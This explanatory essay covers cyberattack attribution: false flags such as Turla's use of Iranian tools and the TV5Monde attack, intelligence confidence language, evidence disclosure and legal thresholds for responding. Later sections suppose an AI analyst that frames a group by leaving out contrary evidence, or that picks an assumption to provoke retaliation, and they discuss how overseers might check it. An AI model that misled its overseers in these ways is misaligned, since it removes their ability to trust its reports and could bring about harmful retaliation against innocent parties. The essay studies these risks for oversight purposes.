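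Symantec thought Turla had probably hijacked the Iranian group's server, and found no evidence that the two groups were cooperating. It was much less sure that Turla meant to frame anyone. On the same day, Turla's tools appeared on two more computers in the network, with no sign that the Iranian group's servers were used. A careful forger would have avoided such an obvious trail. Turla may simply have wanted a way in, or it may have stumbled on the Iranian intrusion and used it to cause some confusion.

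Four months later, the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) added evidence from other victims. In some intrusions, someone using an address associated with an Iranian group had installed the malware, and Turla's servers had later connected to the same copy. Turla needed the right encryption keys to do this. Investigators also recovered a log from one victim showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The NCSC inferred that Turla knew a lot about the Iranian tools but not everywhere they were installed. This suggests that the Iranians were not Turla's partners, since Turla could otherwise have asked them where the tools were.

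The most revealing evidence came from the Iranian group's own computers, where Turla had installed malware and copied files, lists of victims, login details and a record of what the operators typed. Turla had also taken the code it needed to build its own versions of Neuron. The NCSC concluded that Neuron and Nautilus were "very likely" Iranian in origin, and that the people behind the tools "almost certainly" did not know Turla was using them.

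This conclusion weakened one of Symantec's arguments. Symantec had decided that only Turla used the software wrapper, partly because the wrapper also appeared on the program that installed Neuron, which is weaker evidence if Neuron was Iranian. Symantec had other evidence, including a 2017 attack on a British educational target in which a known Turla tool had installed the same version of Mimikatz. That evidence is good as long as Turla hadn't borrowed that tool as well.

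The US National Security Agency worked on the investigation with the NCSC and published a nearly identical advisory on the same day (NSA, 2019). The advisory therefore adds another agency's authority but little independent evidence. FireEye, which had also linked the Iranian group to Tehran, did not vouch for the finding. Its analyst John Hultquist said in Computer Weekly's *Alleged state hackers adapting to cover their tracks, says NCSC* that the company "has not independently confirmed" it, but that the activity was consistent with Turla's past behaviour.

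FireEye was not disputing the conclusion. Symantec could see one victim's network, while the agencies had evidence from many victims and from the attackers' side. The NCSC reports that data moved from the Iranian group's computers to Turla's, but doesn't explain how anyone observed this. Outsiders can check whether two pieces of malware are similar, but they have to trust the agencies about the theft.

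The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) later tied Turla's operations against France to Unit 61240 of the FSB's Centre 16. The UK and the EU blamed the same centre for the attack on Poland's power grid. The statement does not discuss the Iranian tools.

### TV5Monde

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. They also seized its social media accounts, where they posted propaganda for Islamic State (ISIS) and changed the profile pictures to a black screen with the word "CYBERCALIPHATE". A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed responsibility, according to the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*.

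*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), describes how people immediately and widely assumed that the Cyber Caliphate was responsible, and feared what else ISIS might be able to do online. The motive also seemed to fit, since an attack on a major Western broadcaster would spread fear. But anyone who had taken over the accounts could have posted the slogans.

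France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, could examine the broadcaster's computers almost at once. Its *Attaque informatique contre TV5 Monde* (2015) reports that it sent four experts the morning after the attack, and that 13 people were at the station by evening. The magazine L'Express later obtained the agency's confidential report. According to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*, investigators found that the intruders had been moving through the network since January. The attack had come through addresses in Brazil, and American experts told L'Express that the attackers had used a Cyrillic keyboard.

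A forger could easily have supplied the keyboard setting, and a jihadist group could have had Russian-speaking members. Davis and colleagues recount that by June 2015, FireEye had traced the attack to APT28 from its infrastructure, malware and timestamps. To do this, FireEye had to compare evidence from the attack with records of what APT28 had done before.

Officials only slowly became more definite about who was responsible. In June 2015, a judicial source said only that the inquiry was "at this stage looking towards" APT28, according to DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015). The World (2016) reported that intelligence services believed APT28 was responsible. In 2018, the UK government listed CyberCaliphate among the names associated with the GRU, but did not include the attack on TV5Monde in its list of GRU attacks.

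France itself did not publicly blame the GRU until ten years after the attack, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence, according to The Kyiv Independent's *France accuses Russia of escalating cyberattacks since 2021*. The French statement mentions TV5Monde in a single sentence and offers no evidence about that attack. Russia's reason for attacking the station is unclear, and Davis and colleagues call the attack's objectives "obscure". Motive therefore did little to support the case against Russia, although it had made the wrong suspect more believable.

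### What a contradiction can settle

When two traces conflict, investigators still have to work out which one is misleading. Symantec had to consider whether the Iranian group had developed the altered Mimikatz itself. The conflict in the Olympic case was easier to resolve because the wiper could not run without its startup routine, while the attackers could change the header without affecting what the program did. When traces disagree, the ones the attack depended on are usually safer to believe.

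If the header had matched the code, the test would have given Kaspersky more reason to suspect Lazarus. An analyst who dismisses an inconvenient clue as planted, without such a test, can defend almost any theory. When an AI system calls a clue a false flag, an overseer should therefore ask the system what it would have expected to find if the clue were genuine.

Forgers can learn from these investigations too. Davis and colleagues warned in 2017 that if analysts began to treat one kind of clue like DNA, skilled attackers would fake it. The Olympic forgery came the next year, and Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk compared it to leaving someone else's DNA at a crime scene. As far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had previously used the kind of clue the attackers forged for attribution, but they had apparently guessed that somebody would. A later forger can read Kaspersky's report and avoid the same inconsistency.

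### The false flags nobody found

A completely successful false flag appears in the record as an ordinary attribution to the wrong group, so no one can calculate a success rate from the exposed cases. If investigators have exposed three false flags and there were no others, none succeeded. If 27 more remain hidden, 90% succeeded, yet the public record would look the same. Researchers can plant false clues themselves and count how many an analyst catches, but that measures performance only on the forgeries they thought to make.

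The exposed cases may also make forgers look clumsier than they are, because attackers who forget to fake a header, or who use their own servers alongside stolen ones, are easier to catch. An undetected false flag can mislead analysts who later compare new attacks with it.

Some practitioners are confident that false flags fail against well-placed investigators. Computer Weekly quotes the NCSC's Paul Chichester, who said when announcing the Turla findings that even if attackers hide their identity, "our capabilities will ultimately identify them". Richard Bejtlich of the security firm Corelight pointed out that Symantec, ESET and Kaspersky had discussed the problem before the NCSC did. He took this as proof that company analysts can see through false flags and that national agencies can support those analysts.

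They are probably partly right. An attacker can edit a file before releasing it, but an agency already inside the attacker's computers may see the edits being made. To fool that agency, the attacker would have to fake all its preparations too, without knowing that anyone was watching.

But this advantage depends on watching the right computers. An agency that could see only the Iranian group's servers would have seen them deliver malware for Turla, and might have blamed Iran with more confidence than an outsider. Davis and colleagues also note that very few countries are thought to have such sophisticated intelligence. An agency that has been fooled may not know it, and Chichester also has a reason to sound confident, since attackers who expect to be exposed may be deterred.

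Establishing who was responsible can also take a long time. The US and the UK took 32 months to publicly blame Russia for the Olympic attack. Anyone who had to respond in the first week could have found researchers who blamed Russia, China or North Korea. Cisco Talos warned at the time that a guilty government could cite mistaken attributions when denying responsibility, and that the organisations with the best secret evidence might be the least willing to correct them.

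## What does an intelligence agency mean by "high confidence"?

Britain's NCSC judged it "very likely" that Turla's borrowed tools were Iranian in origin. ESET blamed Sandworm for the attack on Poland's power grid with "medium confidence". "Very likely" describes how probable it is that a judgement is true, while "medium confidence" describes how well founded the analyst thinks the judgement is, given its sources and reasoning.

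ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the US rules on both. ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the US intelligence agencies, which must all follow the directive. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the directive to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after a faulty intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

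### Seven bands of likelihood

Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from two sets of terms, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
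| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of the probability bands are wide. If analysts were well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often they were right, between 20 and 45 of every hundred suspects they called "likely" attackers would be innocent. Attributions are too rarely confirmed for anyone to check calibration this way, but readers can see from the numbers how much error the analyst is admitting to.

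The directive's scale stops at 99%, so analysts following it have no term for 100%. Public statements sometimes go further. SC Media reported that Rob Joyce, then the cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that when the White House names a country from its podium, "that's 100 percent".

### Why confidence is harder to define

Analysts usually rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that X very likely did it" breaks the rule.

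The rule arose because senior officials complained that such sentences were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the president's daily briefing to separate the two statements. This account comes from a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI (2024) released, although research for it ended in April 2019.

Separating the sentences didn't settle what the levels meant. According to the university's paper, the directive's 2007 version required confidence levels without defining them. The 2015 version lists possible grounds for confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but gives no test for "high". Agencies developed their own criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception.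 Two agencies could therefore agree that an attack might be a false flag and still report different confidence levels, because only one of them considered the potential for deception.

The paper uses two invented forecasts to show how likelihood and confidence are connected. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is plausible. In the second, they judge that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade but have low confidence in that judgment, a combination the paper calls nonsensical.

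The earlier planted-code calculation shows why. It gave a 69% chance that group X was responsible, which is "likely", but it relied on a guess that other attackers planted the code 10% of the time. An analyst could sensibly report "likely" with low confidence because the result depends so heavily on that guess. Another analyst who reached 69% without such a guess could report the same likelihood with more confidence.

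Now suppose the first analyst thinks that planting rates of 1%, 10% and 50% are equally plausible. The average rate is about 20%, which reduces the likelihood ratio to about 4.4 and belief in X to about 52%, or a "roughly even chance". Doubt about the assumption has lowered the estimated likelihood of X. An analyst who seriously doubts the basis for a judgement can't also be 95% sure that it is true.

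The university's authors considered four remedies:

- **Reinforce** the levels by giving every agency the same clear definitions.
- **Refine** them by rebuilding the concept.
- **Replace** them with some other way to express uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

They did not choose one, and instead asked their readers to respond to a survey. They doubted that better definitions would be enough, because they suspected that the concept itself was faulty. They also noticed that most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default, and readers learn very little from a default label. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already tried one alternative in 1976, using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. TrendAI now grades evidence in a similar way, with letters and numbers.

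Security companies write their own definitions. At Sophos, high confidence requires consistent reporting from multiple sources, few assumptions and a low potential for deception. ESET's "medium" may not mean the same as another company's "moderate", so anyone comparing two attributions needs both definitions.

### What analysts have to disclose

The directive is more useful on what analysts must tell readers about their sources. They must describe anything that affects a source's quality, including its access to the information, possible bias, motives and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. An analyst citing a piece of malware would have to say who else could have obtained or altered it, and one citing an informant in a gang who blames a rival gang would have to mention the rivalry.

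Analysts must also distinguish evidence from assumptions. They must state any assumption that the argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Symantec's report, for example, mistakenly treated the Neuron tool as Turla's own. If it had labelled this as an assumption, readers would have known which argument to doubt when the NCSC announced that Neuron was Iranian.

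Analysts also have to assess plausible rival explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large, and acknowledge significant evidence against their own conclusion. In an attribution, the rival explanations usually include a false flag and another group using the same tools. Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators, which are future findings that would change the judgement. Naming them in advance makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later.

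Under ODNI's rules, analysts still should not avoid a difficult judgement merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

### One judgement, two confidence levels

In January 2017, ODNI published a declassified assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. It covered the theft and release of Democratic Party documents, intrusions into state election systems, and propaganda. Three months earlier, the government had said that its intelligence agencies were "confident" that Russia was behind the hack but gave no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out.

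The agencies that wrote the assessment agreed that Russia was responsible. Their confidence differed on one judgement, that President Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it, and the NSA had moderate confidence. Rid and Buchanan would expect roughly this kind of difference, since a motive is harder to establish than a break-in.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes how the split arose. The first draft combined three Russian goals in one finding: to undermine faith in American democracy, to denigrate Hillary Clinton and to help Trump. Everyone at the drafting meeting accepted high confidence for the first two, which had several good sources. The NSA and a few others objected to the third because it had few sources, nothing corroborated it, and another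 explanation was possible. The drafters then made it a separate judgement. If they had left the goals together, the weakest claim would have carried the same high confidence as the other two.

Two official reviews later examined the assessment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, under a Republican chairman, released the first, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, in 2020. The committee found no significant problems with the analysts' methods, though it noted that the analysts, who were short of time, had not formally compared competing hypotheses. It thought that both confidence levels were reasonable and that the agencies had debated them openly. It found support for the judgement about Trump in Russian leaders' public comments, state media and specific intelligence reports.

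The CIA review was more critical. John Ratcliffe, Trump's appointee as the agency's director, ordered it in May 2025. The reviewers concluded that the "aspired" judgement had not merited high confidence. By the assessment's definition, high confidence generally meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but for this judgement the assessment emphasised a single secret CIA report. The reviewers agreed with the assessment's reading of that report, although a senior officer said of one important clause that "five people read it five ways".

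The reviewers also found that the authors left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. In one case, the authors cited the part of a report that supported their other findings and omitted the part that conflicted with this finding. The CIA's lead authors had less than a week to write the draft. Even so, the reviewers considered much of the work more rigorous than most intelligence assessments and called it "defensible" as a whole.

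The reviews conflict most directly over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia that the FBI wanted to include. One official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that there was no "visibility" into the dossier's sources. The agencies compromised by putting a two-page summary in an annex to the most secret version of the assessment. According to the committee, the agencies did not use the material in the body of the assessment or to support any judgement, but the CIA says the body did refer to the annex, in the fourth supporting point for the "aspired" judgement. The committee may not have counted a reference as use, but readers will reasonably take a reference in a list of supporting points as support.

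The politics around both reviews make them harder to weigh. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused the CIA's director of encouraging people to rewrite history. But the CIA reviewers have the better argument about the label, because moderate confidence fits the assessment's own definitions more closely. The committee had asked a looser question, whether each side had reasonable grounds and a fair hearing. Neither review found that Putin had not wanted Trump to win, and the judgement that he did could be true even if the assessment overstated how well founded it was.

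### When an AI system does some of the analysis

Directive 203 does not explicitly mention technology, so McMahon worked out what an AI tool would have to supply for an analyst to comply with it. The tool would have to cite the original documents, so the analyst could retrace its findings, and mark which words came directly from them. It would also have to separate facts from descriptions of them. McMahon imagines a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy drive through red lights and the wrong way up a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect "drove evasively" has replaced the facts with a conclusion. The phrase "Sandworm-style malware" in an attribution also replaces facts with a conclusion.

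The US agencies now have a separate directive on AI, number 505, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025). Under it, staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject a system's findings. Agencies must audit their systems periodically and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practical. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. This exception could matter a good deal for attribution, which often depends on secret sources.

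In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information. According to MeriTalk, it sets out how analysts should cite AI-generated reports and describe the credibility of their sources. A sample citation from the software company Babel Street names the AI platform and gives the full prompt, so readers can see what the analyst asked, but the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice.

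In March 2026, ODNI was developing further standards, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) mentions no change to Directive 203. In 2024, McMahon had proposed changing the directive to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their evidence and reasoning. McMahon was responding to studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. An analyst who does that is still accountable under Directive 505, but that accountability may consist of little more than a signature.

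### A vague attribution, rewritten

Suppose an AI system investigates an attack on a port and reports: "We have high confidence that Freedonia very likely attacked the port. The malware and infrastructure are consistent with its hackers." This puts confidence and likelihood in one sentence. It also gives no alternatives, and "consistent with" is a weak claim, because the same evidence may be consistent with several other attackers. Here is a version that follows Directive 203 more closely:

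> On 3 March, a program erased files on 40 of the port's computers. It shares an uncommon routine with two older programs that analysts have linked to group X, and it contacted a server that X used last year. Group X probably carried out the attack. We have low confidence in this judgement because both clues come from one file, and a security company published the routine in January, so other attackers could have copied it. We assume that few of them did. If copying is common, the chance that X was responsible is no better than even. A criminal gang could have carried out the attack, but nobody has demanded money. Another state could have imitated X, and we have found nothing that rules this out. Payment records linking X to the server on the day of the attack would strengthen our judgement, and finding that an unrelated group has the same program would weaken it. Nothing in this attack shows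 whether Freedonia's government ordered it, and the link between X and Freedonia comes from two company reports. An AI system wrote this assessment from the port's logs and a malware library.

The rewritten version is longer and much less impressive. It describes the same malware and server, but the accusation against Freedonia now depends on two old reports, and "high confidence" has become "low". An official who was ready to accuse Freedonia after reading the first version would probably want more evidence after reading the second.

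### What a dishonest author can still do

A system trying to frame group X could submit the second version word for word. If the port's logs also showed that the intruder logged in with a password that a different group had stolen, the system would only have to leave that out, and every sentence in the report would still be true. This is selective reporting, which means presenting true evidence for one conclusion and omitting the evidence against it.

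Directive 203 requires authors to acknowledge significant contrary evidence, but readers can't tell from the assessment alone whether any has been left out. The CIA's reviewers discovered the omitted reports about Putin because they had access to intelligence that the assessment did not cite. An overseer who receives only an AI system's finished report cannot check it against uncited evidence.

The other requirements are just as easy to satisfy dishonestly. An author can choose weak alternatives to reject, or name indicators that nobody will ever look for. Modest wording may even help such an author, since readers tend to trust a report that admits its weaknesses. The stated reasoning could also be sound but differ from how the system reached its answer. McMahon cites a principle from the US standards agency NIST that an AI system's explanations should correctly reflect its process, but readers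 can't tell whether they do from how well a report is organised.

The directive does address problems with the analysts who write reports, chiefly bias and political pressure. Agencies train their analysts every year, review their reports against the standards and have an ombuds to hear complaints. These measures work best on people who are trying to comply. McMahon, citing the researcher Welton Chang, also notes that following the standards is different from being right. For an AI system that may have reasons to mislead, an overseer could apply the rule about sources and describe the system's access to the evidence and what it might gain from a particular answer, as an analyst would for an informant.

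The standards do make some lies riskier. The overseer can look up the date if the system writes that a security company published the routine in January, but has no such detail to check if the system writes only that the malware is "consistent with" Freedonia's hackers.

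## How much proof is needed before accusing or responding?

When a government publicly blames another for a cyberattack, it often gives outsiders very little to check. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023), a study for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, compared 164 such accusations: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a confidence level or likelihood.

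Even when a government mentions its evidence, the mention may be of little use. Germany once cited "reliable findings" without describing them, and a third of Australia's public attribution statements referred to advice from its intelligence agencies. Technical advisories, which agencies publish to help companies defend themselves, are much more useful because they list addresses, malware and methods that anyone can look for. In 2020 the US began to issue them alongside some of its political statements and indictments. But as Rupp and Paulus point out, these details link an attack to a threat actor, not to a state, so an outsider may be able to confirm the threat actor and still have to take the government's word for who sponsored it.

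Other governments sometimes endorse an accusation without having the evidence themselves. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) quotes the Czech foreign ministry, which condemned cyberattacks on Georgia after its allies had blamed Russia. The ministry admitted it did not have "the primary forensic evidence" but saw no reason to doubt its allies.

Accusations are also hard to compare. Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 well-known attacks in their RAND study and found that investigators had no standard method for assessing evidence and no common measure of confidence. The timing of accusations also varied. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for an attack on the power grid before the energy ministry had set up its commission to investigate. But the US government had still not formally accused anyone of stealing 21.5 million personnel records from its Office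 of Personnel Management in 2015, although most observers thought China had done it.

### Why governments hold evidence back

The usual explanation for withholding evidence is that publishing it reveals how a government got it. If officials quote an intercepted conversation, the speakers will move to another channel. Rupp and Paulus add that a government that publishes strong evidence once may feel obliged to do so every time.

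Security companies face a similar problem with data from their customers' machines. *Toward transparent and trustworthy attribution of cyberthreats*, by Havránek, Kálnai and Kubátová, describes a trade-off between exactness and verifiability. An investigator who uses all the evidence, including confidential data, can identify the attacker more precisely, but outsiders have to trust the investigator. Relying only on evidence that can be published makes the conclusion easier to check but may make it vaguer.

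International law does not require governments to make their attributions verifiable. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, lists eleven countries, including the US, the UK, France and Germany, that have affirmed that no state has to publish the evidence behind an attribution. The US softened its position slightly in 2021. It repeated that there was no legal duty, but said that public attributions should include enough evidence for cross-checking "wherever feasible", which is presumably for the accusing government to judge.

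### What an indictment adds

Criminal charges are the main exception to this reticence. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures. The FBI cited similarities in code and overlaps in infrastructure with earlier North Korean attacks, but gave little detail. Several security specialists doubted the conclusion, and a company called Norse claimed that a Sony insider was responsible. The FBI then disclosed that the hackers had mistakenly used internet addresses that only North Korea used. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a named North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

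Keitner writes in *Attribution by Indictment* that those charges "finally put these doubts to rest". They also gave sceptics more details to dispute, because an indictment has to name people and describe what each of them did, while a press statement can just blame "North Korea". The 2014 charges against five Chinese army officers ran to 56 pages, with a photograph of each officer and a list of known aliases. Anyone who knows that an officer was somewhere else, or that an alias belongs to another person, can contradict those charges.

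Intelligence analysts can write "probably", but Keitner notes that indictments contain no such qualifiers. Prosecutors are supposed to bring charges only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough for a conviction. The legal minimum is lower, since a grand jury, the panel of citizens that approves federal charges, needs only "probable cause", which the US Supreme Court has described as "not a high bar".

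Indictments mostly lack technical evidence. Eichensehr observes that they contain less of it than the best company reports, so readers learn in great detail what the prosecutors believe but not always how they know it. Few of the accused appear in court. One exception is Su Bin, a Chinese businessman whom Canadian police arrested in 2014 and who later pleaded guilty in the US to conspiring to steal military data. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has said that as a general rule it can give no weight to an allegation's inclusion in an indictment.

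### Publish the evidence, or create a referee

Eichensehr proposes that international law require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to release enough evidence for others to crosscheck the claim. They might repeat the analysis or combine the published evidence with their own. A state could still keep quiet about an attack. The evidence would have to make the accusation more likely than not, a standard Eichensehr calls a "verifiable preponderance". This would be the minimum, and graver accusations would need more. Eichensehr's model is Mandiant's report on APT1, which came with more than 3,000 indicators of compromise that other companies could look for.

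An invented case shows the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The power grid fails in a city in State A, which falsely blames State B. State B can't refute the charge because State A gives no evidence for it to examine. State A then argues that states evidently do attack power grids, and attacks one itself. Customary international law develops partly from what states do, so a false story about their behaviour can distort that law. State A's argument would fail if other states refused to count accusations made without evidence.

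Governments might object that the rule would expose their sources. Eichensehr replies that detailed indictments and company reports show how much governments can often publish without exposing them. But these cases are a biased sample, since they include only those that somebody was able or willing to publish. We can learn little from them about an attribution that depends on one informant, where the government would have to either stay silent or expose the informant. Eichensehr accepts that the rule might lead to fewer accusations and prefers a smaller number of credible ones.

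The rule would also be harder on countries with few investigators of their own, and a state could meet it with fabricated evidence. The gap that Rupp and Paulus identified is another problem. Other companies can cross-check malware and addresses, but those link an attack to a cluster. If the link from the cluster to a government comes from an intercept, the published evidence might show that the cluster was more likely than not responsible, but the accusation against the state would be almost as hard to check as before.

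Others have proposed an international body to investigate attacks. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states that would hear the accused government's defence and could rule on damages. Microsoft proposed a body of government and outside experts. Davis and colleagues, whose study Microsoft funded, would exclude governments because they hide evidence, have political reasons to shape the findings and would steer investigators away from their own operations.

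The proposed Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations in many countries. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would examine the technical evidence, and other members would try to find faults in its conclusions. The consortium would then publish its evidence, findings and confidence level. A permanent body could use the same names and methods from case to case and help victims who can't afford an investigation.

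The RAND researchers concede that some cases need secret intelligence, and that the consortium would then have to say it could not reach a confident answer. Eichensehr sees this as part of a dilemma, because governments may corrupt the consortium if they join, but without them it may lack the evidence for the most important cases. It would also be hard to recruit members from countries such as China, whose officials have repeatedly called attribution nearly impossible. Without such members, much of the world might distrust the results.

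Eichensehr would therefore add such a body to the existing mix of governments, companies and researchers rather than replace them with it. Competitors have a reason to look for each other's mistakes, as Norse did with the FBI, although Norse seems to have been wrong. A company that can't safely accuse its own government can still help investigate another one. But companies also gain publicity from naming a culprit quickly, and several may rely on the same earlier report.

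The duty to publish seems more useful to an overseer than having a referee, because it makes a claim easier to check, whoever wrote it. A referee mostly gives the overseer another institution to trust, and neither idea can make intercepted communications public.

### What the law requires before a state hits back

Accusing a state is different from showing that it broke the law. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, separates technical and political attribution from legal attribution, and only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed a wrongful act. The main rules make a state responsible for the actions of its own agencies and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under those rules, a government that merely tolerated a criminal gang would not normally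 be responsible for the gang's attack, though it might have breached another obligation.

The attack must also have been illegal. Lawyers generally agree that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, so a victim that correctly identifies a spy may be limited to unfriendly but lawful responses, such as expelling diplomats. States often do this without giving any evidence.

If the attack was illegal, the victim may take countermeasures. These are steps short of force, such as disabling the responsible state's servers, that would normally break international law but are lawful as a response to that state's wrongdoing. The victim must prove its case if challenged. According to CCDCOE, the standard of proof is unsettled, but international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", meaning evidence that the claim is substantially more likely than not to be true.

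According to CCDCOE, a state deciding how to respond to a cyberattack must act as a reasonable state would. A state that meets this standard can still blame the wrong country, and if it takes countermeasures against that country, CCDCOE considers them wrongful even if the mistake was reasonable.

In a paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, Jeremy K. Davis (who was not on the RAND team) argues that this amounts to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Yet the law accepts reasonable errors in self-defence, where a state may use military force. A state that made an honest mistake could therefore break the law by disabling the wrong country's servers but not by bombing that country. Jeremy Davis proposes instead that the standard become stricter as the response becomes more severe.

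Other lawyers think the law on the use of force is already fairly strict. The US told the United Nations in 2001 that it had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda had a central role in the September 11 attacks, and it had used similar language about earlier strikes. Eichensehr cautions that nobody knows whether the US thought it was legally required to have such evidence. The ICJ has suggested that graver accusations need stronger proof. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the same position but notes that the victim of a severe attack may be less able to collect good evidence.

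Lawyers also disagree about who may respond. If hackers working for a state attack Poland, it is unclear whether Germany may take countermeasures on Poland's behalf. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law* (2024) finds too little evidence that countries in Germany's position currently have that right, although support for it is growing.

### How sure is sure enough?

The legal standards have no agreed percentages, but it is possible to work out how sure someone should be from what each mistake would cost. Let *C* be the cost of acting against the wrong party, and *M* the cost of failing to act against the right one. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

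*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If acting against the wrong party is as harmful as failing to act against the right one, the threshold for acting is 50% confidence, which lawyers call "more likely than not". If acting against the wrong party is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%.

Many defensive steps don't need the formula. A company should patch the hole the intruders used and reset the passwords they stole, whoever they were. Eichensehr makes the same point about technical warnings, which can help other companies protect themselves without naming a state. Other steps depend only a little on who the attacker is. If group X is a suspect, the company might search its network for X's other known tools. Searching wastes some time if the guess is wrong, but not searching could leave the intruders inside.

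The ratios in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how far the threshold can move.

| Step | Cost of a wrongful act compared with a wrongful failure to act | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the hole | Does not depend on who attacked | No threshold |
| Search for X's other tools | One ninth | 10% |
| Impose sanctions on X's officers | 4 times | 80% |
| Disable servers in X's country | 19 times | 95% |

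US law requires less proof for sanctions, since the Treasury needs only a "reasonable basis" to impose them. A government can lift sanctions, which makes a mistake less harmful and could justify the lower standard. But a sanctioned officer's government will also treat the sanctions as an accusation, which is harder to withdraw. Someone who thinks a mistake and inaction are equally harmful would impose sanctions when 51% confident about who was responsible.

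For military retaliation, the 95% threshold in the table may be much too low. If striking an innocent country could start a war, a mistake might do 999 times as much harm as restraint. The threshold would then be 99.9%, which is above the top of the US intelligence agencies' scale of likelihood.

A seemingly small change in an assumption can affect which responses are justified. In the planted-code example, lowering the assumed planting rate from 10% to 1% raised the probability that X was guilty from 69% to just over 95%. With the ratios in the table, 69% justifies a search but not sanctions, while 95% narrowly justifies disabling servers in another country. An AI system trying to provoke retaliation against X could report the evidence accurately and choose the lower planting rate, which hardly anyone could prove wrong.

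The calculation also requires estimating the harm from a diplomatic crisis, which nobody can do reliably. Officials who want to retaliate can lower the threshold of proof by exaggerating the harm of holding back. It is therefore sensible for the overseer to estimate these harms without the system's help, and to write the estimates down before hearing who the suspect is. A false flag also makes a mistake more harmful, because acting against the wrong party may give the real attacker what it wanted.

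An overseer can use an AI system's report without fully trusting it. A claim that is only 20% likely to be true is enough to justify a harmless search of the network, but not a move towards sanctions.

### What waiting costs

The formula compares acting with never acting, but an overseer can usually wait for more evidence. Suppose sanctioning the wrong people would cost $40 million, failing to sanction the right ones would cost $10 million, and the suspects are 85% likely to be guilty, which is above the 80% threshold. The expected cost of acting now is $6 million (15% of $40 million), compared with $8.5 million (85% of $10 million) for doing nothing.

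Suppose that payment records will settle the question in a month, and that if the suspects are guilty, the delay will lose 2 million dollars of the benefit of sanctions. Waiting then has an expected cost of 85% of 2 million, or 1.7 million, so it is by far the best choice even though the probability of guilt is already above the threshold for acting. If the delay would instead lose 9 million, because the suspects were about to attack again, waiting would cost about 7.7 million and acting at once would be better. Real evidence rarely settles a case so completely, which makes waiting less attractive than it is in this example.

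The break-in at the Democratic National Committee shows how delay can make an accusation less useful. CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russia in June 2016, and other researchers confirmed its findings by July. The US government first publicly accused Russia only weeks before the November election, imposed sanctions after it, and charged Russian officers in July 2018. Eichensehr doubts that an international body containing all these investigators would have reported as early as CrowdStrike did, and thinks it might not have reported until after the election. Voters would then have read the stolen documents without knowing who had probably stolen them.

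In that case the early answer matched the later ones. But after the attack on the Winter Olympics, a government that acted on the first report it read could easily have retaliated against the wrong country.

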